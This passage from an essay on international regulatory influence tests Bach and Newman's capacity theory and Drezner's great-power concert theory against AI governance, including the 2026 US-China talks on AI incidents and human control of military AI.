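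Bach and Newman multiply a regulator's expertise, coherence and legal power to get its capacity, so a zero on any of them means no capacity. For example, a regulator that scored 0.8 for expertise, 0.9 for coherence and 0.2 for legal power would have a capacity of 0.14. Another that scored 0.6 on all three would reach 0.22, even though its experts are worse and its authority is more divided.

Their first case is the regulation of share dealing. In 1980, only 11 of the 67 countries with stock exchanges banned insider trading. By 1998, 83 of 97 did. The main exporter was the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which first hinted that it might shut out foreigners who hid behind bank secrecy laws and then offered other regulators agreements to share information. Yet America's lead in market size was shrinking. Its stock markets were almost five times the size of the main European ones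 in 1983 but less than twice their size in 1991. If size were decisive, American influence should have fallen.

The United States had about 73% of the world's online consumer sales in 2000 and Europe about 13%, but nearly thirty countries followed Europe's approach to data privacy. They included Japan, Canada and Australia, which had previously regulated more like the United States. Europe had independent privacy regulators, and from 1995 it had a law that let them block transfers of data to countries with weak protection. The United States won only in a dispute over airline passenger records, where its customs officials could stop flights.

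The comparison is persuasive because influence changed with capacity, while market size changed in the opposite direction or hardly at all. But Bach and Newman rely on two policy areas, and they judged capacity qualitatively, already knowing who had won. Online shopping is also a poor measure of the relevant European market, because an American company with few online customers in Europe could still have needed to send its European staff's records home.

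Under the theory, each exporter has a different weakness in AI. The EU's AI Office has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but critics doubt that it has enough experts. In the United States, authority over safety rules is divided because the federal government is fighting state AI laws and Congress has passed no comprehensive one. Authority over exports is not divided, and a single letter took Anthropic's best models offline around the world. As with the airline records, American capacity is greatest where officials can block what crosses the border, so the United States is better at restricting AI than at spreading standards for it.

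The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't fit the multiplication rule. It has expertise but no power to punish anyone, so under that rule its capacity should be zero, yet developers let it test their models. Bach and Newman could fairly reply that their theory concerns unwelcome demands, while the institute depends on developers' consent. A state may be able to export testing methods through expertise alone but need legal power to export duties.

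### Agreement among the great powers

The political scientist Daniel Drezner puts less weight on regulators and more on whether the largest economies agree. Summarising his book *All Politics Is Global* in Cato Unbound (2007), he calls a "great power concert" necessary and sufficient for effective global governance of any cross-border issue. He used "great powers" to mean governments with very large markets, which at the time were the United States and the EU. They agree when the benefits of common rules outweigh the burden of changing their own.

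Drezner tested this on four subjects. The two powers agreed on technical internet issues and financial standards, and global rules followed, although developing countries faced high costs in finance. They disagreed on genetically modified food, and the rest of the world split between the American and European rules. Medicines were the hard case, because campaigners and poorer countries won a public health exception to patent rules in 2001. He argues that the victory was brief, since the United States then signed bilateral trade deals with stricter patent terms.

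In a reply, also in Cato Unbound, Florini says that Drezner badly overstates his case, though she grants that states matter more than many scholars had assumed. The word "effective" is also a problem, because if rules count as effective only when all the great powers follow them, agreement among those powers is necessary by definition.

Bach and Newman also reach a different conclusion from Drezner about privacy. Drezner lists it among the subjects on which countries' rules had hardly converged, while they call the European approach the de facto international standard. Both descriptions fit the facts, because dozens of countries followed Europe and the United States held out. An exporter can have a great deal of influence without an agreement between the great powers. But it can't bind the other great power, and that limit matters more for AI than for privacy. A country that leaves personal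 data unprotected mostly harms the people whose data it is, but one unregulated open-weight model could help a terrorist anywhere.

The United States and China are the powers that have to agree on frontier AI, and they began to do so between September and November 2026. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they also decided to speed up work on military crisis communications. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

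On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned in the same speech that their interests "will not always coincide" (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. In the more general Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

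The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and the dispute over chips continued. Even the incident channel lacks public detail. In the newspaper's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will staff each end of the line. A stolen model and a market crash would require very different people. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

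These talks are a weak test of Drezner's theory. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, which requires little of them, and neither has changed a rule for its own developers. His theory would predict no effective global rules at this stage, and there are none, but three months of diplomacy was unlikely to produce any either way. The theory would be better tested if the two countries agreed on common pre-release tests. If Drezner is right, most other governments should then adopt those tests fairly quickly, and the EU's separate rules should have much less effect on the outcome.

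Coe and Vaynman's account of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that an American and Chinese agreement on AI could make it harder for Indonesia to play one country off against the other, as cooperation between Washington and Moscow did for states that wanted nuclear weapons. Indonesians could well be safer if the agreed rules addressed engineered pathogens, but if the rules mainly protected the two countries' lead in AI, Indonesia would have lost its best means of objecting.

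### When seeking influence defeats itself

Others may stop believing an exporter's promises if it too plainly serves its own interests. After the June order, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that some things mattered more than company revenue and ended her post with "America First. Always". European calls for sovereignty came within days. In Turkey, as EU membership became less likely, more people came to feel that the EU was applying double standards, and the government turned its foreign policy elsewhere.

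This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody measured foreign governments' trust in American supply before and after June, and officials who already wanted public money for European AI had reason to sound alarmed. Self-interest can make an exporter more believable. A company that earns a large part of its revenue abroad has reason to keep its foreign customers connected, and Anthropic worked to restore access as fast as it could. Buyers probably worry less about a supplier's commercial motives than about a government that can overrule the supplier.

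Exporters can also lose influence when other countries adopt their model. The SEC encouraged other countries to set up independent regulators like itself. European countries did so and then linked the new agencies. By 2002, the EU could demand that American financial groups have a single supervisor for all their operations, and American regulators had to revise their rules to meet the European standard. Bach and Newman call this paradoxical because the European system was built on American exports. The United States lost influence, but investors were not obviously worse off, since they had more competent regulators watching over them.

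An exporter of AI rules faces the same choice between training a recipient's officials well enough to test models themselves, which may expose faults in its own companies' products, and training them only to read its forms, which keeps them dependent but does little for anyone's safety. The share-dealing case is a single example, but the mechanism is simple enough that it probably applies to AI too.

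Terms also seem likely to last longer when they suit the recipient. The new EU members kept applying single-market law after joining, while the Hungarian and Polish governments discarded democratic limits on their power. The threat of court fines explains part of that difference. Terms that suit a government may not suit its residents, as the Hungarian judges found.

The Supreme Court's tariff ruling has weakened the threat behind the American trade agreements, so it may soon be clearer whether governments accepted the digital clauses as good policy or only under pressure. Those that thought the clauses were good policy will probably keep them, while those that signed only under pressure will probably start asking for changes or quietly leave incomplete the steps needed to bring the agreements into force.
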